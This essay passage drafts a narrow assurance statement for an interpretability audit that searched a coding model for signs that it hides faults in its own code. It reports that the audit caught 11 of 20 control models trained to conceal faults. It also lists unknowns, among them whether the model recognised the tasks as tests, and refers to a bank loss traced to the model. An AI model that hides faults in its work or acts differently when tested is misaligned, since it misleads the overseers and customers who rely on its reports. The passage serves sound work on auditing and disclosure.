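> This statement applies to version 3.2 of the model only when a programmer reviews and tests the code it suggests before use. Between 2 and 20 November, the company searched the model for signs that it conceals faults in its own code. Two people read the labels of all 2,000 features on the search list and the passages they were based on, and corrected 85 labels. In 1,800 coding tasks, 31 activations exceeded a threshold that the company had set in advance, and reviewers found an innocent explanation for each. The company ran the same search on 40 control models that it had not used to build the list. The search flagged 11 of the 20 that researchers had trained to conceal faults,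 and 3 of the 20 that they had not. The company considers this limited evidence that the model does not conceal faults in tasks of this kind. It gives no opinion on whether the model has hidden aims.

The last sentence serves the same purpose as an auditor's disclaimer. Readers can use the control results to judge the rest. Detecting 11 of only 20 concealing models gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77% for the true detection rate, and the company should publish that range as well.

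The register of residual unknowns would go with the statement:

| What nobody knows | Who is responsible | What follows for now |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate the labels are on the 40% of features unlike those tested | Interpretability researcher | No opinion on hidden aims |
| Whether concealment that arises in ordinary training resembles planted concealment | Head of safety | The company quotes the detection rate for planted cases only |
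| Whether the model recognised the tasks as tests | Head of testing | Staff check a sample of real use every week |
| Whether the labels and the list share mistakes, since one language model produced both | Interpretability researcher | A different model relabels the list before the next release |

The officer would also set the grounds for withdrawal in advance. The company would withdraw the statement and tell its customers within two working days if any of these things happened:

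- Someone changes the model, the autoencoder or the explainer.
- An engineer confirms that the model concealed a fault in real use.
- Researchers find an unlisted feature that is active when the model conceals a fault.
- A repeat of the control test flags fewer than 8 of the 20 concealing models.
- Ninety days pass and nobody has renewed the statement.

After the loss at the bank, the second of these would have applied as soon as the engineers traced the fault to the model. Other customers would have heard within two days that they should stop relying on the statement. The original sentence had no such provision, and the company could have left it on its website while it investigated.

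The narrow statement might not have prevented the loss, because the bank could have read it, assumed that its own engineers would catch any problem, and bought the assistant anyway. But a careful buyer would notice that the search missed nine of the 20 models trained to conceal faults. The buyer could then write its own tests for payment code and keep the assistant from reading or changing them.

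The narrow version is also harder to sell. If a competitor announces that its model shows no sign of hidden aims, many customers will prefer that to a page of figures and exclusions. None of the three proposals removes this disadvantage, but buyers could reduce it by asking every developer how many planted aims its search found, because a company that has never run the controls will be unable to answer.
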